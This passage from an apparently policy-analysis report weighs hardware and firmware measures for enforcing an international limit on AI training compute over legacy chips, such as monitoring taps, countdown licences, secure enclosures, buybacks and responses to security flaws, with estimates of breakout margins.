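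These instruments could work with any generation of chip, and the parties could design them together. Taps on the fast links between individual chips would provide the most information, but adding them would require redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps farther away would capture less of the traffic. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean more than 20 million devices for the present stock. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

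The accuracy of monitoring matters more as the limit on training falls. If the readings at a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could be wrong by 5%, the owner could divert 75,000 of them unnoticed, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about nine hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that outside monitoring works best in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make such small diversions dangerous.

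### Licences through a firmware update

A firmware update could restrict chips that companies have already sold. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licence that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the licence number to prevent reuse, and starts counting down. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

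Petrie estimated that a robust version of the firmware update would take about six months to develop and that companies could deploy it within a year. It requires chips that already reject unsigned firmware, prevent a return to older versions and have memory that their owners cannot easily alter. Public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three conditions. Other Hopper chips probably do too, but the Hopper generation makes up less than a tenth of the legacy stock. Petrie's analysis did not cover Blackwell chips, but if they also qualify, the update could reach about three-fifths of the stock.

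The update does nothing until the owner installs it. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Neither approach would work well on the chips that matter most for a breakout by China. Of the 4 million H100-equivalents in the middle estimate for China, about 2.2 million come from Chinese makers and 1.2 million from smugglers. Only about 0.7 million are foreign chips that Chinese buyers got legally.

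The United States could avoid the licence check in a different way. The chips accept any new firmware that Nvidia signs, so the US government could order the company to sign a version without the check. Petrie considers the risk of a stolen signing key or a disloyal employee, but a manufacturer's own government is a more serious problem for a treaty between rivals.

Licences also have to be shorter than the job they are meant to stop. With a fixed threshold, China's open breakout would need less than four days of computing by the third year, so a party that had just renewed its six-day licences could finish before they ran out. Owners could keep computing for longer by saving up unused licences, unless regulators issued new ones only after owners proved they had used the old ones.

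A technically capable owner could attack the chip itself, for example by disturbing its voltage while it checks a firmware signature. Petrie thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari still rates metering that reuses a chip's existing counters as the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined opponent.

### Adding a secure processor and an enclosure

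A stronger retrofit would put new hardware around the old chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world and checks what the chip does. A sealed enclosure protects both. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and, if the chip has built-in fuses, can also blow them to destroy the chip.

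*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests two ways to add the processor to existing servers. It could plug into a spare expansion slot and read the chip's memory, although a sophisticated owner might feed it false data. It could also replace the network card, so that traffic to other servers would have to pass through it. Either approach could cover Hopper and Blackwell servers, but engineers would have to build a version for each server design, and Google's TPUs would need their own.

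Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of retrofit would take 1 to 3 years, and MIRI's team thinks 1 to 2 years is possible if inspectors are already tracking the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that features built into new chips would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years, to displace older chips from frontier work. That estimate includes the time for old chips to become obsolete, which helps only if the frontier keeps advancing.

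An added processor is easier to disconnect than a built-in one, so its security depends heavily on the enclosure. A seal that only reveals tampering would not deter a government that has openly withdrawn and expelled the inspectors. In that case, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can bypass the controls, and such an enclosure is much harder to add to a finished server than a seal.

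Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if the law required it, and 20% with strong political support. The hardware itself could cost more than this.

### Buying chips back or destroying them

Destroying a chip is the only measure that keeps working after a government leaves the agreement. Inspectors have experience verifying destruction. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and, according to the MIRI proposal, have verifiably destroyed most of them.

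The main obstacle to replacing old chips is cost. A B200 costs about $37,000, or roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent, so replacing the whole legacy stock would cost about $750 billion, three-quarters of what companies may spend on AI infrastructure this year. Buying back just the chips from before 2024 would cost much less but would remove only about 3% of the capacity. Requiring companies to exchange old chips for new protected ones would avoid most of the cash cost.

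Compensation is more practical for small clusters and broken hardware. The MIRI proposal would have governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody could repair them, and would ban unauthorised salvage of parts. It would also let governments buy working chips and run them in monitored sites. This preserves useful hardware, but gives direct control of it to governments, which are the most able to start a breakout.

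### What reaching 90% of the chips would change

Suppose registration and retrofitting have reached 90% of legacy chips two years after the cutover. Of 50 million H100-equivalents, 5 million would remain unprotected. In the reference case, these would make up 1.6% of the world's capacity, a share that dilution alone would take another two and a half years to reach. Wear alone would take about 24 years to reduce the number of usable chips by 90%, assuming 9% fail each year.

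The effect on breakout margins depends on which chips are in the remaining 10%. The example below uses the same project, chip quantities and detection times as the earlier fixed-threshold margins, and assumes the retrofitted chips stay unusable throughout.

| Margin in months, by starting year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, waiting | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Open, 90% of China's chips retrofitted | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
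| Secret, waiting | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Secret, 90% retrofitted but hidden chips missed | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Secret, 90% of hidden chips also found | 45 | 13 | 1 |

If the retrofit misses the hidden chips, it does not improve the agreement's margin, because a secret breakout already leaves others less time than an open one. Finding 90% of the hidden chips would raise the year 3 margin from minus four months to 13 months. That estimate may be optimistic, since a project with 25,000 H100-equivalents would be harder to detect than one with 250,000.

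The gain against open withdrawal also depends on how long the devices take to remove. If China could remove them in two months, a breakout in year 2 would take about 2.2 months instead of 4.2. Slow network links might work better by then, because computing is such a small part of the total time. If rewiring the chips took two months, an open breakout in year 3 would take 3.1 months, compared with 2.2 months after the retrofit.

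If the frontier keeps moving, a retrofit that takes two years comes too late to make much difference. A retrofit that reached 90% of China's chips after one year would lengthen an open breakout from 7.5 months to about five and a half years.

### How a flaw could reopen the path

A serious flaw in protected chips could undo years of progress. Three years after the cutover in the reference case, the chips shipped in the latest year alone have 9.4 times the original legacy capacity. If owners bypassed the protections on those chips, unprotected capacity would rise from 1 to 10.4 times the original legacy capacity, and from 6.4% to 66% of the world total.

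Such flaws are common in security hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Most of these vulnerabilities would not give owners control of a large cluster. An attack that needs laboratory work on every chip would return chips to their owners' control slowly, while one that spreads as software could do so within days.

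Manufacturers can fix some flaws through firmware updates, but a party planning a breakout could keep its chips on the vulnerable version. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block any chip that goes without an update for a set period, such as three months. This would catch owners who put off updating, but not those who had already used the flaw to take control.

Flaws in the hardware itself usually last as long as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The example above involves over 100 times as much capacity. In the reference case, factories would need about nine months to match all the protected capacity built since the cutover, but Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. With production capped at 0.6 a year,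 replacing three years' output would take another three years after the redesign.

To avoid relying on a single design, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. A flaw in one processor would then not be enough to defeat the protection, though the second processor would perhaps double the security overhead from 5% to 10%. Governments could also keep protected chips on the same register as legacy ones. If a flaw appeared, inspectors could then go straight to the affected chips instead of starting a new census of a stock many times larger than the legacy one.
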